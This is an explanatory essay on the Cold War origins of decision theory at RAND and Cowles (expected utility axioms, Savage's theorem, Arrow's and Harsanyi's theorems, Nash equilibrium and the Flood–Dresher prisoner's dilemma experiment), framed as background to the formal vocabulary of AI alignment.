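# Cold War decision science and the formal vocabulary of AI alignment

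## Expected utility and the RAND Corporation, 1944–1954

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend. Most of these systems today learn their behaviour from data, using a training procedure that programmers write. The best known are large language models, networks of billions of adjustable numbers that developers train first to predict the next piece of a text and then to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers can inspect every number and still be unsure what the system will do in a new situation.

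Alignment researchers need to describe the goals of an AI system and the goals of its users precisely enough to reason about the difference. Most of the terms they use for this are borrowed, including preferences, utility functions, equilibria, policies and bargaining. Mathematicians, economists and statisticians, largely in the United States, gave these terms their technical meaning between 1944 and 1968. The American military provided much of the funding for their mathematical study of choice, called decision science here, and the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, was one of its main centers.

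### RAND, Cowles and the Navy

The Army Air Forces set up Project RAND (short for "research and development") to retain the civilian scientists who had helped win the Second World War. *RAND Corporation*, by the operations research society INFORMS, dates the founding contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company to December 1945. According to RAND's *Our History*, the project was first given three weeks to design a satellite. In 1948 RAND split from Douglas and became an independent nonprofit. The Air Force, by then a separate service, kept funding its research, while a loan and a loan guarantee from the Ford Foundation provided $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*.

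RAND's staff of about 200 included mathematicians, engineers, physicists, economists, psychologists and a handful of philosophers, such as the logician Olaf Helmer. Researchers had unusual latitude, and several used time paid for by the Air Force to study what makes a preference rational.

RAND had close ties to the Cowles Commission, a research institute for mathematical economics at the University of Chicago. The economist Jacob Marschak became the commission's director in 1943. Tjalling Koopmans, who succeeded him in 1948, moved its work towards mathematical optimization, as *The Role of the Cowles Commission and RAND Corporation* (Takami 2019) recounts. In January 1949 Koopmans signed a research contract with RAND on the theory of resource allocation. The Navy also provided funding, and in the summer of 1950 its Office of Naval Research brought Marschak to RAND to study logistics and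 inventories, together with Kenneth Arrow, a young economist whose theorem on combining many people's preferences came out of the same circle. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013) later called the outlook of these institutions Cold War rationality.

### From rankings to numbers

The theory these people argued over came from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Its main subject was games, situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. To write down a game's payoffs, von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted numbers for how much a player values each outcome. Many economists of the time doubted that such numbers meant anything and thought it was enough to rank the outcomes.

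In this theory, a preference is a comparison between two outcomes. The notation X ≽ Y means that an agent (a person, a firm, possibly a machine) finds X at least as good as Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written X ~ Y. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists whenever the agent can compare any two of them and the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

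Ordinal utilities represent only the order of the outcomes, so averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two pairs of outcomes. The first pair has utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and the second has utilities 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes unchanged, but it raises the second pair's average to 5, above the first pair's 3.

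Von Neumann and Morgenstern got around this by asking about gambles. They defined a lottery as a list of possible outcomes with a stated probability for each. In one of their examples, a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that has a 50–50 chance of being filled with tea or milk. The choice shows whether the person values coffee closer to tea or to milk, which the ranking alone cannot show.

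We can measure the utility of coffee exactly by repeating the question with different probabilities until the person has no preference between coffee and the gamble. Let tea be A (the best outcome), coffee B and milk C (the worst), with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Suppose the person is indifferent when the gamble offers a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which here is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since the person values B and the gamble equally, u(B) = 0.7.

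The number can also be used to predict the same person's choice between gambles nobody has asked about yet. If the choice is between a 60% chance of coffee and a 45% chance of tea, with milk otherwise in both cases, the expected utilities are 0.42 and 0.45, so someone who goes by expected utility takes the gamble on tea.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, much as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If tea gets 100 and milk gets −100, coffee gets 40, and every choice stays the same. The method also provides no way to compare one person's 0.7 with another's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that they were measuring the utilities of one individual at a time.

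### The four axioms

So far the example has assumed that the agent judges lotteries by their averages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this follows from a set of conditions on preferences alone. Modern textbooks give four. In these conditions, pX + (1−p)Y means the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise, where X and Y may themselves be lotteries.

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
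- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: for any X, Y and Z, and any p above 0, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, there is some probability p for which pX + (1−p)Z ~ Y.

The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

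L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Here O₁, O₂, … are the possible outcomes of L, and p₁, p₂, … are their probabilities. The function u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so any other function that meets the same conditions has the form au + b, where a > 0.

The core of the proof compares each outcome with gambles between the best outcome, A, and the worst, C, assuming the agent is not indifferent between the two. Continuity implies that every other outcome X is exactly as good as some gamble between A and C. The chance of A in that gamble is u(X), as in the coffee example. Independence implies that replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble leaves the lottery equally good. The new lottery can end only in A or C, and multiplying out the probabilities gives the overall chance of A as p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …, which is the expected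 utility. Independence also implies that the agent prefers a larger chance of A, with C otherwise, to a smaller one, so the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. It verifies both that the utility function exists and that it is unique in the sense just given. Abram Demski gives the same four axioms in the theorem's reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish. Because the mathematics is beyond dispute, any disagreement has to be about whether a given agent satisfies the axioms, or ought to.

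Von Neumann and Morgenstern had their own doubts, mostly about completeness, the assumption that a person can always say which of two things is preferable or that they are equally good. They conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for exceptions, and they regarded how often these occur as a question of fact. They noted that a mathematical theory is still possible without completeness, but utility becomes a list of several numbers instead of one. They found this more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not pursue it. They also treated all outcomes as if they occurred at one standard moment.

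Continuity looks odd when one of the outcomes is terrible. It implies that you would accept some small enough chance of death for $10. Many people recoil at this, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

Independence is the axiom most responsible for the averaging in expected utility, but von Neumann and Morgenstern never state it explicitly in their 1944 book. They do give part of the intuition. Milk may improve a cup of tea when the two are served together, but a person in a lottery gets only one or the other, so the chance of winning milk should not affect how tea compares with coffee. Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that the condition itself is implicit in the notation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied the mixing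 operation to "utilities", meaning classes of equally good lotteries, rather than to the lotteries themselves. This makes sense only if replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally good one never changes the mixture's value, which is the independence condition.

Norman Dalkey, a researcher at RAND, seems to have been the first to see the point, in an internal memorandum of December 1949. Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the condition in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) trace Marschak's version to conversations at the Cowles Commission and think it plausible that Nash found the condition on his own. Arrow recalled learning of it partly from corridor discussions at RAND.

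Paul Samuelson of MIT was at first a severe critic of expected utility. *Retrospectives* (Moscati, 2016) describes how the statistician Leonard Savage changed his mind through letters in 1950. Savage first used an argument about bookmaking, that someone whose preferences break the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Samuelson came to prefer the argument about mutually exclusive prizes. By Moscati's account, expected utility then dominated the economics of individual choice under risk until the 1990s.

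### Describing choices and explaining them

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is the model for a family of representation theorems. A representation theorem is a proof that choices obey certain axioms if and only if they can be described as maximizing some function. This is a claim about how choices can be described, but it is easily misread as a claim that the agent has a utility function inside it and consults it when choosing.

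The theorem derives utility numbers from preferences. The 0.7 for coffee summarizes how the person chooses between coffee and particular gambles, so it cannot also cause those choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined numerical utility as the thing for which calculating with expectations is legitimate.

The proof also does not concern the agent's internal workings. If a machine consisted only of an impossibly long table listing a choice for each pair of lotteries, and those choices satisfied the axioms, the machine would have a utility function in the theorem's sense, even though the table contained no utilities. Choices also do not determine which calculation a calculating agent performs. One agent might add up probability-weighted utilities, while another raises e^u for each outcome to the power of that outcome's probability and multiplies the results.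 The product is e^EU, which increases with expected utility, so the two agents would always make the same choices. *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, gives the standard view that rational agents act as if they maximize expected utility and need not do so explicitly. Finding out whether a particular system stores or computes anything like a utility function requires examining how the system works.

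How demanding the axioms are also depends on what counts as a preference. Economists have often identified preference with choice. Completeness then holds automatically, because anyone who faces two options ends up with one of them. Most philosophers regard a preference as a judgement that explains choice, and an agent may have no such judgement. For example, someone asked whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty might pick one if pressed, but deny having found it at least as good as the other. So an argument that equates preferences with choices to establish completeness, and then treats those preferences as motives, uses "preference" in two different senses.

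### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theory took the probabilities in its lotteries as given. They interpreted probability as long-run frequency, but noted in a footnote that one could instead write axioms for probability and preference together. Few important military or business decisions come with long-run frequencies. Savage developed the joint axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954); the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched something similar in 1926 without a full proof. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* traces the economists' standard rational agent from Abraham Wald's statistics to Savage's book. This agent maximizes expected utility using its own probabilities and revises them by Bayes's rule.

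Savage distinguished outcomes, which are what an agent cares about, from states of the world, which are the possible answers to everything the agent is uncertain of and cannot control. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for instance, assigns "wet and miserable" to the states in which it rains and "very comfortable" to the rest. The agent has preferences over acts, and Savage derived everything else in the theory from those preferences.

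A person's choices between bets can reveal their beliefs. Suppose someone can choose between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if at least one of two fair coin tosses comes up heads. If they don't care which bet they get, they are treating rain as having a probability of 3/4. For this method to work in general, the prize must be worth the same whether it rains or not, and a larger prize must not change which event the person would rather bet on. Savage made each of these requirements an axiom. Another axiom requires preferences to be complete and transitive, another rules out an agent who is indifferent to everything, and another requires that events can be split as finely as one likes, so that a ranking of events by likelihood determines exact probabilities.

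The sure-thing principle is the counterpart of independence. It holds that a choice between two acts depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ. Fishburn and Wakker illustrate it with a race between three horses. One bet pays $3, $0 or $7, depending on whether the first, second or third horse wins, and another pays $3, $1 or $5. Both pay $3 if the first horse wins, so only the other two horses should matter. If that shared payment rises to $4, anyone who preferred the first bet should still prefer it.

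From these six axioms (a seventh covers acts with infinitely many outcomes) Savage proved that there are a single probability function P and a utility function u, unique up to zero and unit, such that the agent prefers whichever act has the higher value of

U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. An observer who knew all of the agent's preferences could thus work out both what the agent believes and what it wants. The caveat about description applies here as well, now to beliefs as much as to desires.

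Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every possible act, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. Ten states and four outcomes yield more than a million acts, and Savage's axiom on splitting events requires infinitely many states. Many of these acts are impossible. If a drink of lemonade is better in hot weather, the description of the outcome has to include the weather, or its value will vary with the state. But then the list includes an act that delivers lemonade-in-hot-weather on a cold day, and the agent must rank that act too.

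The sure-thing principle also requires that the agent's acts not influence which state is true. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot treat "I live to eighty" as a state, since quitting changes its probability. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed this restriction in 1965 by letting the probabilities depend on the act. But in his theory preferences no longer determine a unique probability function, and the same preferences can fit two functions that disagree about which of two events is more likely.

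### Small worlds

Savage defined a state of the world as a description that leaves out no relevant aspect of the world. A person who reasoned in such terms would face only one decision in life, how to live, and would make it once and for all. In passages that Modica (1991) quotes in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, Savage called this idea stimulating but "highly unrealistic". He thought no one could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way.

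In practice, people carve out what Savage called a small world. They ignore most of the distinctions between states and consider only a few, such as whether it rains or whether the Republican or the Democrat wins. The theory suits decisions of this kind, where someone can list in advance what might happen and what would follow from each act. Savage hoped that such isolated decisions reproduce the structure of the grand decision in miniature, and he based any claim that the theory was realistic on that hope. He tried to define exactly when a small world is good enough, but his test compared it with the grand world it came from. Nobody can write down the grand world, and he admitted that he found the result "unsatisfactory" for this reason.

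An agent may also suspect that the list of states omits something without being able to say what. Modica built a model of such an agent, and one of the first of Savage's assumptions to fail in it is that an act which yields the same outcome in every listed state is as good as having that outcome for certain. An agent who suspects a gap in the list has reason to treat the two differently.

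## Combining many people's preferences, 1948–1955

Expected utility theory covers one agent at a time, but RAND's analysts wanted to apply it to whole countries. In the summer of 1948 they were using game theory to study diplomatic conflict and war between the United States and the Soviet Union. To define the payoffs in each game, they needed a utility function for each side.

Kenneth Arrow, then 26, was visiting from the Cowles Commission. He recalled in *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987) that Olaf Helmer told him of a worry about the payoffs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived utility from the preferences of an individual, so Helmer asked what a utility function meant for the Soviet Union, which is not an individual.

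Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with this. In 1938 Abram Bergson had proposed a social welfare function, which gives a single number for how good a situation is for a society. Helmer asked Arrow to write up an explanation. Arrow started from people's rankings, since he thought utility numbers only expressed rankings, and looked for a rule for combining them into one. Within weeks he had proved that no rule meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

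RAND issued the result as a paper dated September 26, 1948. (Arrow later misdated his RAND summer in a much-reprinted reminiscence, which has confused the history.) He published the journal version, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, in 1950, crediting both RAND and the Cowles Commission. His book *Social Choice and Individual Values* followed in 1951. According to RAND (2017), it laid the foundation for the modern study of social choice, the rules that turn many people's preferences into one ranking or decision.

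### Majority cycles

The obvious rule is majority voting, where society prefers one option to another if most people do. Arrow's article shows how this can go wrong when three voters choose among disarmament, cold war and hot war.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Disarmament | Cold war | Hot war |
| Voter 2 | Cold war | Hot war | Disarmament |
| Voter 3 | Hot war | Disarmament | Cold war |

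Voters 1 and 3 prefer disarmament to cold war. Voters 1 and 2 prefer cold war to hot war. But voters 2 and 3 prefer hot war to disarmament, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. No utility function can represent the majority's preferences, because the number for disarmament would have to be higher than itself. If a country's preferences form a cycle like this, Helmer's analysts cannot write down payoffs for it.

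Cycles also give power to whoever sets the agenda. If the voters first choose between disarmament and cold war, and the winner then faces hot war, hot war wins. If they first choose between cold war and hot war instead, disarmament wins. Arrow thought Congress had recently faced such a case when choosing among no federal aid for schools, aid for public schools only, and aid for both public and parochial schools.

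Arrow had come across these cycles a few years earlier, when he asked how shareholders with different expectations would choose a company's investments, and had dismissed them as a nuisance. He had found them independently of the Marquis de Condorcet, who described them in 1785.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his successors studied the properties of particular voting methods, whereas Arrow started with a set of properties and asked which methods have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives Arrow's conditions in what has become their standard form. The conditions apply to any rule that takes one ranking from each person, with ties allowed, and returns a social preference relation.

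- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the social preference is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences society always adopts, whatever everyone else prefers.

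Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of people. Majority voting, for example, fails the social ordering condition.

In 1950 Arrow used two conditions in place of weak Pareto: an option never loses ground in the social ranking because people come to like it more, and no social preference is fixed in advance. He also tried to prove the theorem for a restricted range of rankings, but Julian Blau found a mistake in that version in 1957. Requiring the rule to work for all rankings fixes the mistake. Arrow originally called the result an impossibility theorem, but changed the name to "possibility theorem" to please Tjalling Koopmans, his boss at Cowles, who thought the original was too pessimistic.

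### How one person's power spreads

Arrow first thought that a rule could avoid a single dictator by letting different people decide different pairs of options. When he tried to construct an example, he found that anyone who could decide one pair could also decide all the others.

Suppose society ranks x above y whenever Ann does and everyone else disagrees. Let Ann rank the options in the order x, y, z, and let everyone else rank them y, z, x. Society ranks x above y by assumption, and y above z because everyone does. By transitivity, it must also rank x above z, although only Ann does. By independence, nobody's opinion of y can affect this comparison, so society ranks x above z whenever Ann does and everyone else disagrees.

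The same argument works for the next pair. If Ann ranks the options y, x, z and everyone else ranks them z, y, x, society puts y above x by unanimity and x above z by the previous step. It therefore puts y above z, although again only Ann ranks them that way. Repeating this argument gives Ann power over every pair.

Ann also gets her way when the others are indifferent or divided. Suppose she ranks the options x, z, y, while everyone else puts z first. Society puts x above z because Ann does, and z above y because everyone does. It therefore puts x above y however the others rank those two, so Ann is a dictator.

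The remaining question is why anyone should have power over even one pair. A group is decisive if society adopts every strict preference that all its members share. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. Any decisive group of two or more people can be split in two. Suppose the first part ranks the options x, y, z, the second part y, z, x, and everyone outside the group z, x, y. These are the rankings from the voting cycle, with groups in place of voters.

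Society puts y above z, because everyone in the decisive group does. If society also puts x above z, the first part of the group has prevailed over everyone else. If it does not, then z is at least as good as x, so y is above x, and the second part has prevailed. Either way, the spreading argument shows that the part that prevailed is itself decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person.

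### The independence condition

Each of these steps requires independence, because that condition extends a result from one set of rankings to all the others. Arrow told Kelly that independence had seemed very natural to him in 1948, and that he might have been more disturbed if he had realized how crucial it was.

Many familiar methods violate it. In one that clubs often use, each voter gives 4 points to a first choice, 3 to a second, 2 to a third and 1 to a fourth. Suppose two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Then x beats z by 10 points to 8. If the first two voters move y to the bottom of their lists, x and z tie at 10 points each, though no voter has changed their ranking of x relative to z.

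Arrow considered this dependence a defect, but the position of y may also be evidence of how much a voter cares about the difference between x and z. That difference might matter more to a voter who puts two other candidates between x and z than to one who ranks them side by side, and the independence condition forbids using this information. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) calls the condition an unfortunate idea and traces it to economists' unreflective use of logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation can test it.

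The philosopher W. V. Quine worked on the independence condition at RAND in the summer of 1949. His security clearance had not arrived, so RAND gave him harmless projects, one of which was Arrow's theorem. *On Quine on Arrow* (Salles, 2017) describes the three memoranda that resulted. Quine treated each person's ranking as a set of ordered pairs, with (x, y) in the set if the person ranks x above y. He proved that a rule satisfies independence exactly when it builds the social set from the individual sets, and possibly some fixed ones, using only intersection, union and complement.

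Quine then added two conditions from his RAND colleague Norman Dalkey, that the rule treat all options alike and all people alike. Under each remaining rule, society ranks x above y exactly when the number of people who do so is on a fixed list of numbers. For majority voting, the list contains every number above half the population. With the three voters in the table, every such rule either produces a cycle or declares all three options tied. Salles suspects that Quine tried and failed to find his own proof of Arrow's theorem.

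### What rankings leave out

Arrow's rules ignore how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. If Ann slightly prefers x and Bob would be ruined by it, their rankings look the same as if Ann were desperate for x and Bob hardly cared. Developers who train language models on people's choices between two answers collect information much like these rankings. Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. His restatement of the theorem begins, "If we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility".

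Allowing such comparisons makes it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Suppose Ann's utilities are 10 for x and 8 for y, Bob's are 1 and 9, and the two scales have the same unit. The totals are 11 for x and 17 for y, so society prefers y. Ranking options by their totals works for any combination of utilities, is always transitive, respects unanimity, and has no dictator. It violates Arrow's independence condition, because the social ranking can change when people's rankings stay the same and only the strengths of their preferences change. But it satisfies a similar condition, that the social ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for those two options.

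To add people's utilities, we need more than a separate measure of how strongly each person prefers things. We also need some reason to say that one of Ann's units equals one of Bob's. The unit of each scale is arbitrary, so we can multiply Ann's numbers by ten. The totals are then 101 for x and 89 for y, and society prefers x. Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to cover different assumptions about what can be measured and compared. Arrow never found a basis for comparing one person's units with another's. In 1986 he described himself to Kelly as a would-be utilitarian stuck on the question "What are those objects we are adding up?"

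Another way out is to give up unrestricted domain. Arrow had worked out one such case at Cowles, after drawing left-wing and right-wing parties on a line during a lunch conversation. If every voter has a favorite point on the line and likes parties less the further they are from it in either direction, majority preferences cannot cycle. The economist Duncan Black published the same result before Arrow wrote his up. In his 1950 article, Arrow concluded that avoiding the problem requires people's values to be similar enough, which is an assumption about the society that no voting rule can guarantee.

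### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow's options involve no uncertainty, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi added uncertainty by applying the expected utility axioms to society as well as to its members.

Harsanyi was in Australia, far from RAND's offices in Santa Monica, when his 1955 article appeared. He had studied economics in the evenings in Sydney while working in factories and offices, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Harsanyi, John Charles*. By 1955 he was a lecturer at the University of Queensland, where he mainly taught correspondence courses, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *John C. Harsanyi* (2001). A Rockefeller fellowship took him to Stanford the following year, and Arrow supervised his doctorate there. These biographies mention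 no military funding for the 1955 article. Its connection to RAND and Cowles is mathematical, since Harsanyi took his axioms from Jacob Marschak's 1950 paper.

The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and lotteries over a set of outcomes. It assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. Mongin (1994) gives the conclusion in the form

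W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where W is society's utility function, u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions of the n individuals, and the a's and b are constants. Social utility is thus a weighted sum of individual utilities. A stronger unanimity condition makes the weights positive: if a lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, society must prefer it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result with an example of two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. On each person's scale, a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. An apple is worth 0.6 to Ann, and a strawberry is worth 0.8 to Bob. Society's scale is set to 1 when both get bananas and 0 when both get coconuts. The example also assumes that society assigns 0.5 to one of them getting a banana and the other a coconut, whoever gets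 the banana. What is the social utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

Two gambles are each decided by a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both gambles, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so both people are indifferent between the gambles, and society must be too. If the social utility of two coconuts is set to zero, the social utility of "apple and strawberry" therefore equals that of "apple and coconut" plus that of "coconut and strawberry".

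Each of these can be worked out from one person's preferences. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent too, so society is indifferent, and "apple and coconut" is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, "coconut and strawberry" is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The answer is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, a weighted sum in which Ann and Bob each have a weight of 0.5.

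Harsanyi's method violates Arrow's independence condition, because it uses preferences between gambles to settle a choice between outcomes that are certain. Arrow came to think this was reasonable. When Kelly asked him which open problem in social choice he most wanted solved, Arrow chose the problem of finding a weaker independence condition that would allow this kind of reasoning.

### Fairness and the source of the weights

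Suppose there is only one banana, and whoever does not get it gets a coconut. Giving the banana to Ann or giving it to Bob has a social utility of 0.5 either way, so tossing a coin for it also has an expected social utility of 0.5, no better than handing it to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer, because it gives Bob a chance. If he is right, society's preferences should not satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility, even if that axiom is reasonable for individuals. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that getting a fair chance is part of the outcome, but then "Ann gets the banana" no longer fully describes an outcome.

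The unanimity condition raises a different problem about equality. In the apple and strawberry example, the first gamble either gives both Ann and Bob fruit they like or gives both of them coconuts. The second always gives one of them a coconut and the other something better. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself could prefer the first gamble, even though neither Ann nor Bob does. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves lists this among the reasons to doubt that society should always follow unanimous preferences between gambles.

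People can also agree because they have made different mistakes. Two neighbours might both want to take a dispute to court because each is 90% sure of winning, but at least one of them is badly wrong. Harsanyi's theorem avoids such cases by giving everyone the same stated probabilities. Unanimity is much less persuasive when each person has their own probabilities, as in Savage's theory.

Sen and the economist John Weymark questioned whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures how people choose between gambles. If Ann is unusually cautious, her utilities will reflect her caution as well as how much she enjoys each fruit. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one.

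Even if that reply succeeds, the theorem does not determine the weights. Ann's weight of 0.5 came from a judgement that giving her the banana and Bob the coconut is halfway between the best and worst outcomes. If society put that outcome at 0.7, Ann's weight would be 0.7 and Bob's 0.3, and every condition of the theorem would still hold. Harsanyi had another argument for equal weights, first published in 1953. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society and would therefore want to maximize average utility. But this observer has to know whether it is better to be Ann with a banana or Bob with a banana, which is the kind of comparison between people that Arrow had left out.

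## Equilibrium, bargaining and commitment, 1950–1968

Arrow and Harsanyi looked for a single ranking that a whole society could act on. RAND's analysts also had to consider countries that had no common ranking and no authority above them, so they needed a theory of what each side would do given what it expected the other to do.

Von Neumann had solved the simplest case in 1928: the zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Suppose an attacker can raid one of two bases, and the defender can guard only one. A raid gains nothing if the base is guarded. Otherwise it gains 3 at the large base and 1 at the small one. If the attacker always goes for the large base, the defender will guard it. But if the attacker picks the large base with probability 1/4, the expected gain is 3/4 whichever base the defender guards. The defender can hold the attacker to the same expected gain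 by guarding the large base with probability 3/4.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, the highest payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the other can limit them, provided both may randomize. Neither player has to guess what the other is thinking. The theorem does not apply to nuclear war, because both sides can lose and the game is therefore not zero-sum.

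### Nash equilibrium

John Nash dealt with the general case as a doctoral student at Princeton, with funding from the Atomic Energy Commission. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, again provided that players may randomize.

Nash's proof starts from any combination of strategies and finds each player's best replies to the others' strategies. This links every combination to one or more combinations of best replies. A theorem from topology guarantees that at least one combination is among the best replies to itself, which makes it an equilibrium.

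Von Neumann's reaction was polite but unenthusiastic. Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium gives players much less guidance. If two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Knowing this doesn't help a driver choose a side, and keeping left guarantees nothing if the other driver keeps right. An equilibrium can also be bad for every player.

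### The Flood–Dresher experiment

In January 1950 the RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment with a game of this last kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they wanted to know whether people who could not make binding agreements would learn to play the equilibrium. Their subjects were the economist Armen Alchian of UCLA and the mathematician John Williams of RAND. In each round both men chose between two moves, now called cooperating and defecting. The table gives their payoffs in cents, Alchian's first.

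| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Alchian and Williams each earn more by defecting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium of a single round is therefore for both to defect, although they would both earn more by cooperating.

Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, named the game the prisoner's dilemma and gave it a story. The police hold two prisoners in separate cells and invite each to testify against the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves three years. Testifying saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both stay silent than if both testify.

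Alchian and Williams played 100 rounds, communicating only through their moves. If both had always defected, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and $1. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reports that Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65 cents. According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. Ridley (1996), in *The Origins of Virtue*, reports that both cooperated in 60 rounds. These counts fit the earnings exactly and imply that both men defected in 14 rounds.

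Both players wrote comments as they went. Williams saw the value of cooperating early, and Alchian saw it after about ten rounds. But cooperation paid Williams twice as much as Alchian, and Alchian kept defecting now and then to even things up. Williams punished him by defecting on the next move. "The stinker," he wrote after one such round. Alchian complained in his log, "He won't share. He'll punish me for trying!" They both cooperated from round 83 to round 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

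If Alchian had defected in every fifth round and Williams had put up with it, each would have earned 60 cents, which is 10 cents more for Alchian and 40 cents less for Williams than under steady cooperation. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Fairness vs Goodness*, sides with Williams because steady cooperation produces the largest total. Alchian evidently thought that an equal split was worth some loss in the total, and the payoff table gives no basis for choosing between the two views.

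### Repeated games

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the idea that people tend to play equilibrium strategies. Nash disagreed in a comment printed with their report and reproduced by Roth. He argued that the players had played one long game with many moves. A strategy for that game is a complete plan, including how to react to the other player's earlier moves.

Strictly speaking, the long game has the same equilibrium outcome as the short one. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect there. What they do in round 99 cannot affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash doubted that anyone would reason through 100 rounds this way. He expected people to play roughly as if the game had no fixed end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness" near the finish, which is close to what happened.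 He was more surprised by how much money the players had wasted, and remarked that "one would have thought them more rational."

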